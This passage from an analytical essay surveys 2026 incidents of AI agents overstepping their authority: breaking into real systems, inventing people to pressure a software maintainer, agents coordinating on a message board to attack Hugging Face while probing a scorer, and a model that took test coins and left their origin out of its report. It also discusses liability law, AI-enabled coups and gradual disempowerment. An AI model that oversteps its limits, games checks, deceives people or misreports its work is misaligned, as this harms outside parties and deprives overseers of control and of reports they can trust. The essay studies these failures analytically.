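A later experiment measured how often agents exceed the authority a user has given them. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University reported in October 2026 that agents did so in 19.2% of thousands of test runs.

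AI systems may sometimes overstep because they have lost an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an AI agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox it started deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. SmarterArticles suggests that the program lost the rule when it condensed the mail to fit its working memory. When Yue asked afterwards, the agent replied that it remembered the rule and had broken it. That reply is poor evidence that it had kept the rule, because her question had just mentioned it. A system that overrides an instruction it still has is more worrying than one that loses the instruction, which is a faulty instrument, and the 19.2% may include both.

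### The British tests

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, all on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

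Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the five remaining models took none. These figures can't be treated as failure rates, because a single agent took most of the actions as part of one sustained effort and the runs weren't independent. That agent left messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

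Considerable evidence supports the view that AI is an instrument. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible to solve without going beyond it. The programmer Simon Willison described the institute, rather than the AI, as the attacker, writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies".

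But agents also exceeded their limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to stay within them. AISI admits that it never specifically told them to leave outsiders alone, but according to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks they were to attack and named several systems as out of scope. Scientific American reports that AISI called the Mythos 5 episode its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

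AISI can't yet say whether, or when, the agent understood that the maintainer was real. This matters because if it took him for a character in the exercise, it was lying as part of a game. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such acts "genie behavior". The term suits either reading, because in the stories the master makes the wish and the genie chooses how to grant it.

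Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, has also gone out of bounds in independent tests. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that it attempted supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people build into their own.

Gooding finds OpenAI's comparison of the two models unintentionally comical, because the company presents Astra as the better aligned. OpenAI bases this claim partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as the other model. Both results could be right, because a hacking exercise gives a model far more reason to attack someone than most coding tasks do. OpenAI adds that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, which limits what the company's figures can show.

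### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident so far began as a test. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Some that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on their main message board. About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on its servers and obtained some private data before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

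The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to work out the answer to any of their tasks. But they had read a paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would also check whether they had used the permitted method, so they spent days trying to get past that check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that they appeared to be after the answers themselves, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. Reaching the scorer or getting information about it was a reason for 97 of them, and the main reason for about 60. Finding solutions or other agents' records was a reason for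 89, and helping other agents was a reason for 21. An AI model classified the reasons, and METR did not have time to check the results carefully.

METR's finding fits the view of AI as an instrument in one respect. The agents acted to get a passing score, which their training had rewarded, and not out of hostility to Hugging Face. But OpenAI had set the test to find out what its models could do, and a model that fools the scorer defeats that purpose, so the agents were working against the people who wanted to learn from the test.

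Most of the evidence that people were at fault comes from OpenAI's own account. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. The agents ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also had a monitoring system that, in its current form, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI wasn't running it on these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs. In late May, one team had seen an agent using a message board and forbidden internet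 access.

Training may have contributed too. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test system for ways to cheat became more common during one training run that fed into the main model, and that the training then reinforced them.

None of this explains how the agents organised themselves. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably make the volunteer fail its own task. An agent concerned only with the task OpenAI had given it would have refused to volunteer. Many of the volunteers had little to lose because they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, but METR also found one with a very large budget left that other agents persuaded to go ahead. OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training models to work in teams.

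The agents also recognised that they were going beyond what they were allowed to do. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on when another agent ordered it to, posting "GO" with a six-minute deadline. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

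OpenAI accurately describes the actions as ones "that no human directed", but that description also suits a company that has to answer to customers and regulators. METR's account is more independent but also has limits. Its investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report.

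### Anthropic's three break-ins

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models attacked what they found, as the exercise had asked them to.

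The instrument reading is at its strongest in these cases, and Anthropic adopts it. It saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. This conclusion also suits Anthropic, so it is worth checking against what each of the three models did when signs appeared that the targets were real:

- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had scanned about 9,000 others and broken into one.
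- Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its malicious software would be wrong on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. The software ran on 15 real systems.
- Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

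A false belief is a good excuse for a system that would have stopped if it had known the truth. This excuse applies to the research model and perhaps to Mythos 5, but less well to Opus 4.7. Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, and rightly adds that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend.

Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta have also acknowledged break-ins by their models, which both companies traced to misconfigured tests. Irregular had again misconfigured the test in Meta's case. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had bypassed restrictions meant to contain them.

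### Cases disclosed since October

More cases came to light in the autumn. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports 19 incidents on OpenAI's reporting page by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, a model asked to find public information got into an organisation's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. It didn't tell its evaluators. In another, a model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had at first blocked its request.

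A third model needed cryptocurrency for a programming task and spent test coins, which had no real value, from a stranger's account. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, the model considered whether this was ethical, decided that the owner had effectively abandoned the funds, and left their origin out of its final report. OpenAI concluded that a model can substitute its own judgement about harm for the owner's permission. The company took three months to find the case, so its list can't be complete.

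In the latest incident on the list, from 6 October, a model used to check other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports about the results of an evaluation.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed three more actions by its agents. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that they sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip, used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying, and submitted a federal form. The form matters most because the agents had been explicitly told not to submit it. A gap in the rules can't explain that, unless the agents had lost the instruction, as Yue's agent may have done.

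There is less evidence from ordinary business use. Cross cites a survey by Salt Security in which nearly half of security and technology professionals confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an AI agent in the past year. Suspecting such an action takes much less evidence than confirming one, and Salt Security sells protection against them. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) found that several American banks had further limited what their own agents could access and how long they could run. No bank had yet suffered an incident of this kind.

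### What would separate the two readings

Reading more transcripts is unlikely to settle the matter, because both sides can accept the same transcript and still disagree. A more useful test would be to change one part of the set-up and see whether the system still takes the unauthorized action.

| What researchers change | Expected if the set-up explains the act | Expected if the system has an end of its own | Evidence so far |
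|---|---|---|---|
| They make the task solvable by permitted means | It stops | It continues | AISI saw it continue in some runs |
| They make clear that the target is real and off limits | It stops | It continues, perhaps in secret | One of Anthropic's models stopped and another didn't; most OpenAI agents on the board joined an attack they knew to be out of scope |
| They let the system finish its task | It stops | It continues | One OpenAI agent kept developing a forbidden internet connection after its task had ended, according to Financiarul |
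| They give it an unrelated task | It does something else, suited to the new task | It works towards the same end again | METR had no mandate to look for a wider pattern |

The first three changes can be misleading. An agent that carries on after its task has ended may be acting from habit, like the rat that keeps pressing the lever. The last change is the most informative, because no single set-up could explain a system that worked towards the same end through many unrelated tasks, even though this made it do worse at each of them and people had plainly forbidden it. None of the published cases is close to this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all had versions of the same assignment, and Anthropic's were all following instructions to capture a hidden piece of data.

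There is therefore strong evidence that current systems choose their own means, including forbidden and deceptive ones, but only weak evidence that they have final goals of their own. The closest thing to such a goal is that some OpenAI agents were willing to give up their own task for the other agents, which nobody had set as a goal.

According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Yoshua Bengio suspects that OpenAI's automatic graders had rewarded cheating because they did not detect it. If he is right, developers would know what to fix, but a goal that comes from training can still be the system's own.

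### A grass that escaped

Genetically engineered organisms have also spread without authorisation. In the early 2000s Scotts, an American lawn-care company, and Monsanto were developing a creeping bentgrass for golf courses that could survive a common weedkiller. In 2003 the wind carried pollen and seed out of their test fields in Oregon. Government scientists found that the pollen had fertilised other bentgrass up to 21 kilometres away. Scotts agreed in 2007 to pay a $500,000 penalty. In 2010 the grass turned up along irrigation ditches in another Oregon county, probably after spreading from fields across the border in Idaho.

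Nobody chose this spread or the attack on Hugging Face, but people made both possible by where and how they ran the trials. Seed that landed on a road died there, but when something blocked OpenAI's agents, they looked for another route and shared what they found with the other agents.

The bentgrass was much harder to get rid of than the agents, however. Hugging Face could lock the agents out, and each stopped for good when its run ended. The bentgrass needed only water and soil, and it was still growing in Oregon years later. Its spread was also easier to predict. A botanist who knew the wind and the range of the pollen could have said roughly where to look for it, but nobody reading the instructions for ExploitGym could have guessed that the agents would end up in Hugging Face's systems.

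## Who owns AI, who answers for it and who gains power

Joy quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, that describes two possible futures. Either machines make all their own decisions, or people keep control of them, which in practice means control by a tiny elite. Ordinary people might still control a car or a personal computer, but their fate would depend on the elite's character. A ruthless elite might exterminate them, a humane one might use propaganda to lower the birth rate until they died out, and a soft-hearted one might keep them healthy and busy with hobbies, like domestic animals.

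There are other possibilities. Kaczynski goes from "people keep control" to "a few people keep control" with little argument beyond remarking that elites already run large systems. But many people now share power over those systems, though very unequally, because voters can dismiss governments, workers can strike and customers can go elsewhere. He needed to show that this sharing would end. His reason for thinking it would was that an elite with such machines would not need anyone else's work, an idea several researchers have since developed in detail.

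The two futures can also overlap. An elite might own the machines and still follow their advice on everything, because no human could check it. To find out whose instrument an AI system is, it helps to ask who controls it, who gains from it and who is liable when it does harm.

### Four kinds of owner

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI agent to handle claims. At least four parties could call the agent theirs in some sense.

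| | What they control | What they gain | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, safeguards, and whether to keep offering the model | Fees, and knowledge of how people use it | Injured people, customers and regulators |
| Deploying organisation (the insurer) | The task, the tools and the permissions | Lower costs | Policyholders and regulators |
| User (a claims clerk) | Individual instructions | Time | The employer |
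| State | The law, and what it buys for itself | Taxes, and uses in war and policing | Voters and courts, where they are free to |

The four don't always want the same thing. If the clerk tells the agent to reject valid claims and it refuses, it may be following rules that the developer trained into it, in which case it is the developer's instrument and not the clerk's. Disobeying one owner is therefore weak evidence that an AI system serves only itself.

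Divided control also makes it easier to shift blame. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* quotes Loris Degioanni, founder of the cybersecurity company Sysdig, who says that people set an agent's goals and supply its means, while the agent decides how to achieve those goals. When it chooses badly, the insurer can blame its training and the developer can blame its permissions.

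### Blaming the bean

American courts had already dealt with a similar excuse in biotechnology. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, wanted soybeans that could survive the weedkiller Roundup without paying Monsanto's price for them. According to the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, he bought ordinary beans from a grain elevator, where they would normally have been sold as food. Most were descended from Monsanto's patented seed. He planted them, sprayed the field with weedkiller, and replanted seed from the surviving plants for eight generations.

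A patent holder who sells an article can't stop the buyer from using or reselling it, but the buyer may not make copies. Bowman, a farmer, argued that he hadn't made any, because soybeans copy themselves. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 9–0 on 13 May 2013, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bowman v. Monsanto Co*. Justice Elena Kagan called it a "blame-the-bean defense" and pointed out that the beans had not produced eight crops on their own, in a passage reprinted in Biofortified's *High court rules that farmers make seeds* (2013).

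The Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Farmer loses seed patent case* that the ruling credited farmers with something nature does. The group is right about the biology, but the court was asking who had arranged for the beans to multiply and who stood to profit, and that was Bowman in both cases. A court can accept that a thing acts by itself and still hold the person who used it responsible.

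The case is a weaker precedent for AI than this suggests, because Bowman wanted the copies, whereas a company whose agent breaks into a stranger's computer usually didn't want the break-in. Pollen that blows into a neighbour's field would be a closer comparison, and Kagan left that sort of case open. PLI, an American organisation that trains lawyers, quotes her as saying that self-replication might in another case "occur outside the purchaser's control". A month later, organic growers asked a federal appeals court for protection from Monsanto's patents, but the court didn't need to decide the question because Monsanto had promised not to sue growers whose crops contained only traces of its genes.

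### Can a company blame its chatbot?

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could apply for one after travelling. According to another page of the airline's website, he couldn't, and the airline refused to pay. He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

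Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, quotes the tribunal's reply that this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity". The tribunal found this remarkable and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, the tribunal also found that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

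The "separate entity" argument was the tribunal's reading of what the airline said, according to the Canadian law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024), though writers on AI often cite the case as the one in which a company tried to blame its AI and lost. The firm also notes that apparently nobody gave evidence about what the chatbot was or who had programmed it. Other courts don't have to follow the decision. Still, the airline would probably have lost however the chatbot was classified. If it was a tool, the airline had published false information, and if it was more like an employee, companies are generally liable for what employees tell customers in the course of their work.

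California has made the principle law. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes her bill, AB 316, as a simple guardrail, and the law firm Baker Botts reports that it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers three of the four kinds of owner in the insurance example, and could also cover the state when it uses AI itself.

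Defendants may still argue that their AI didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can also argue that others were at fault. So an insurer can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that no sensible company would have expected what the agent did, and much the same evidence might support both arguments.

How much the statute helps victims will therefore depend on how courts describe what happened. Hardly anyone could have predicted that agents taking a hacking test would attack Hugging Face, but it was much easier to predict that an agent with internet access might get around an obstacle. Each incident that a company discloses makes such behaviour easier to predict, which weakens any later company's defence that it could not have foreseen it.

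### Defective products in Europe

The European Union has gone further by letting many claims succeed without proof that the manufacturer was careless. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If the technology is so complex that proving this would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both.

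Under the directive, courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. The product's autonomy therefore does not excuse the manufacturer and may even help the victim's case.

The directive has large gaps, however. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data that they don't use exclusively for work. A company can't claim under it when an AI agent breaks into its servers, and neither can a person who has lost only money. Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed that defence. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to help people sue when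 somebody was at fault for harm caused by AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw it.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model that was researching public spending on health got past blocks and entered four Australian government systems, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Live Science reports that the portal held totals rather than patients' individual claims. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned what the model had done in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address.

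OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered for the company before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised, called the breach accidental and said that the response was "not good enough". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he explained the email by saying that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact technical people. He said that OpenAI would in future notify victims before it had all the facts, and that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

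OpenAI clearly owned this agent. It had developed the model, was running it and had set its task, and Kwon did not try to shift the blame to the model. Still, the company seems unlikely to face any penalty. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says the agent broke no current law, but the lack of an investigation doesn't establish that. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) notes that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave no direct answer when reporters asked.

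Such cases are hard to prosecute because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And The Looming Problem Of Criminal Scienter* describes a hypothetical struggling hospital that has an AI agent code and bill for its treatments. If the agent billed for treatment that nobody received, a prosecutor would normally have to prove that a person knew about the fraud or intended it. FBI director Kash Patel has suggested that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes, according to Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026). That approach would miss every case in which a company was merely careless.

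One remedy is to make the lack of care itself a crime. On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the OpenAI Medicare breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that one of them only asks the government to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, for a company whose AI model does harm that it took no reasonable steps to prevent. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that a bill on AI is due next year.

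The government also plans to make AI companies report incidents, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome. The details matter, because Kwon agreed that Australia might never have noticed the breach if OpenAI hadn't written, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* recounts. A company that cares only about money will report a breach if

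$$F_r < d\,F_h$$

where *F_r* is the penalty for a breach it reports, *F_h* the penalty for one it hides and *d* the chance that somebody discovers a hidden one. If *d* is 5% and hiding a breach costs $100 million, the company keeps quiet unless the penalty for a reported breach is below $5 million. This is a good argument for the review's suggestion that companies which report promptly should get some legal protection. It is also an argument for very large penalties for those that don't, although the AI researcher Toby Walsh, whom Bot Mutiny quotes, doubts that any fine is large enough for such wealthy companies and wants their leaders to be criminally liable.

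In the Los Angeles Times, Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared AI developers to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked. He wasn't sure how far the comparison went. The traditional law on tigers is stricter than he implied. In England and most American states, the keeper of a dangerous wild animal usually has to pay for injuries it causes even if the cage was locked. Courts can hold the keeper liable without denying that the tiger has goals of its own. The law can also treat an AI as its owner's instrument, whatever it does and whatever goals it turns out to have.

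### Should an AI answer for itself?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", which would be responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. Companies are already legal persons, so the status needn't imply a mind. It would let a victim sue the robot without working out which of its several makers was at fault, and a compulsory insurance fund could pay.

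More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed the proposal in an open letter, and the Commission never adopted it. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued the same year that people could use robots with legal personhood to shield themselves from liability. This objection seems right for the present. A developer could place a risky system in a legal person with almost no money, leaving victims to sue an entity that could pay them little. Compulsory insurance would prevent the worst cases, but governments can require developers to carry it without making AI systems legal persons.

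Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein give a different reason for granting AI legal rights. If an AI system has goals of its own and people can switch it off at will, it has a strong incentive to disempower them first. If it could own property and enforce contracts, it might do better by trading with them. But this helps only if AI systems have lasting goals, and the evidence that they do is still weak. Rights would also be hard to take back, and an AI that could own property might accumulate a lot of it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

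### Seizing power with fewer people

Liability works only while courts can enforce their judgments against the people who control AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group might use AI to put itself beyond the courts' reach. Today, anyone who seizes power needs help from soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. In August 1991, an attempted coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

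Suppose a plot needs the help of *n* people, and each independently has a probability *p* of refusing or giving it away. It survives with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 2%, there is a 13% chance that nobody refuses in a plot that needs 100 people. If AI can do the work of 95 of them, the chance rises to 90%. These figures are only illustrative, since real plots can survive a few refusals, but they show why replacing accomplices could matter more than making any one of them more capable.

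Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could have this effect. Heads of state or companies could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly train a system to serve them while it appears to serve everyone, and the system might pass on this loyalty if AI helps to build its successors. Or a few people inside a company or government could have sole use of AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design. An elected leader might use such advantages to dismantle courts and elections gradually, without using military force.

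These dangers come from AI as an instrument. A plotter would want a system that obeys its owner perfectly, while a system that refuses to break the law could do what the troops in Moscow did. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, inspecting them for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. Because the copies of a model would refuse or obey more or less together, training could be a better safeguard than human conscience if it worked, but it could offer no protection if it failed.

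Inspecting AI models for hidden loyalties may be feasible. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to it failed. Outside inspectors would therefore need much more access than companies normally give. Someone who secretly made a model loyal to them would also hide this more carefully than the researchers hid their objective.

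Such coups are probably some way off. Today's armies and police forces consist mostly of people, and AI can't arrest anyone without robots that nobody can yet build in sufficient numbers. Several companies also have models of similar ability, so a plotter's opponents would have AI too. Davidson and colleagues accept that this balance would help, which is why they worry about sole access. A plotter who relies on AI agents must also trust them, and companies have not yet managed to keep their agents within much simpler limits. But AI might reduce the number of accomplices a plot needs long before it can replace them all, and a government can become more dangerous while still needing some of its soldiers.

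### The intelligence curse

Governments might also neglect their people even if no one seizes power. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. Some governments with large oil revenues have invested little in their people because they didn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine think that AI able to do most work could have the same effect everywhere. Companies would replace junior staff first and work their way up, and governments would come to draw most of their revenue from AI and its owners.

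In 2024, income and payroll taxes on individuals brought in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, though some of that was tax on investments. The government therefore benefits financially when people can earn. Suppose it spends $150,000 on a child's schooling, which adds $600,000 to the child's lifetime earnings. At a 30% tax rate, the government gets back $180,000, which is $30,000 more than it spent. If AI cuts the extra earnings to $60,000, the government gets back only $18,000, and if it cared only about revenue, it would stop paying for the schooling.

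Most democratic governments also care about other things. They spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly no longer work but do vote. Joy quotes a similar hope from the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would drive prices too high for people to survive, but that governments could tax those industries and support everyone "in high style", perhaps for a long while. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982.

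The evidence on oil is also too mixed to give the analogy firm support. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in the North Sea in 1969 and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil began to have this effect only in the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and could keep the profits.

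If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a lot whether governments or companies own the AI. But oil states are an imperfect guide in either case. They still need people to be soldiers, police and civil servants, and those people can demand something in return, whereas Drago and Laine worry about AI that could fill those jobs too. The vote may protect people who have lost their economic value, as it protects pensioners, but most other voters in pensioners' societies still work. No country has yet tested whether elections survive when most voters don't work.

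Drago and Laine don't think the outcome is inevitable. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and to spread it widely, so that ordinary people keep some bargaining power. But employers buy the technology, and many would prefer the kind that cuts their wage costs.

### Losing control without a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors describe a future in which nobody is in charge, unlike a coup, which has a leader, or the intelligence curse, which benefits rulers. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve human needs partly because they run on human effort. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs or political ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, although every step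 may look sensible to whoever takes it.

The process could reinforce itself, because companies that depend little on people could use their money to influence laws, and governments that depend little on voters could use AI to influence what voters believe. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or an AI that plots against anyone. Their scenario closely resembles Kaczynski's first future, in which people drift into depending on machines that they can't safely turn off, but it adds competition as the cause.

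If half of an economy's companies let AI make all their decisions and grew by 5% a year, while the other half kept people in charge and grew by 3%, the companies with people in charge would make up 28% of the total after 50 years and 13% after a century. Nobody would have decided on this, and many of the owners might regret it. A law that applied to all the companies would remove the advantage of doing without people, but it would work best if many countries adopted it, because countries compete too.

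Another objection is that people would still own the companies and have the vote, and could ask AI advisers to look after their interests. Loyal advisers should notice the problem and warn people in time. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that good advice to individuals doesn't solve a collective problem. A loyal adviser might tell each owner to automate, because an owner who held back alone would only lose money. But loyal advisers might also help people negotiate and enforce a common rule, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

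The theory is also hard to test, because almost any increase in the use of AI fits it, including increases that leave people richer and freer. When Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about people merging with robots, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Kulveit and colleagues would find that worrying, but people have also got used to trains and anaesthetics and been better off. Clearer evidence for the theory would be a case where most people wanted to stop relying on an AI system and had the legal right to stop, but couldn't.

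The Medicare breach is a small example of reliance on AI. After its agents got into other people's systems, OpenAI had to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar cases, far more than people could read. According to Information Age, OpenAI was using its own AI models for the search, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, adds that the company had used AI to help write its email to Australia about the breach. People still directed the search and could have stopped it, but what they could tell parliament depended partly on what the models found.

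### Owners who still need other people

Owners of biotechnology and nanotechnology have also become powerful, but they have always needed other people's cooperation. According to the Press Herald, Monsanto had an estimated 90% of the American soybean market at the time of Bowman's case. That gave it great power over prices, but its income depended on farmers buying its seed each year and courts stopping them from growing their own. Kevin Collins, a patent lawyer quoted in Washington University in St. Louis' *Supreme Court decision closes loophole in Monsanto’s business model*, said the ruling kept Monsanto's customers from setting up "farm-factories" to compete with it.

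Patents also expire, and courts can limit them. Monsanto's patent on its first Roundup-resistant soybeans ran out in 2015, and the University of Arkansas released a variety with the same trait that farmers could replant freely. A month after ruling against Bowman, the Supreme Court held that nobody can patent a naturally occurring human gene. The decision ended Myriad Genetics' monopoly on testing two genes linked to breast cancer, and rivals announced cheaper tests almost at once. A company that keeps an AI model secret doesn't depend on a patent, so its control has no expiry date, although competitors may overtake it.

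Makers of nanomaterials have had even less power over their customers. The German company Bayer opened a large carbon nanotube plant in 2010 but left the business in 2013 because too few buyers had found a use for the nanotubes. The owner of a working nanofactory would need far fewer workers, but would still depend on designers and suppliers.

For now, AI companies are in much the same position as Monsanto. They need engineers, chipmakers, electricity suppliers, investors and paying customers, all of whom can withdraw. OpenAI also needs a reputation for safety, which may be one reason it dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Live Science, the model had trouble staying within its task and asking for authorisation. The theories about coups, the intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment all concern what happens if AI begins to do the work that these companies and their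 governments now need people to do.
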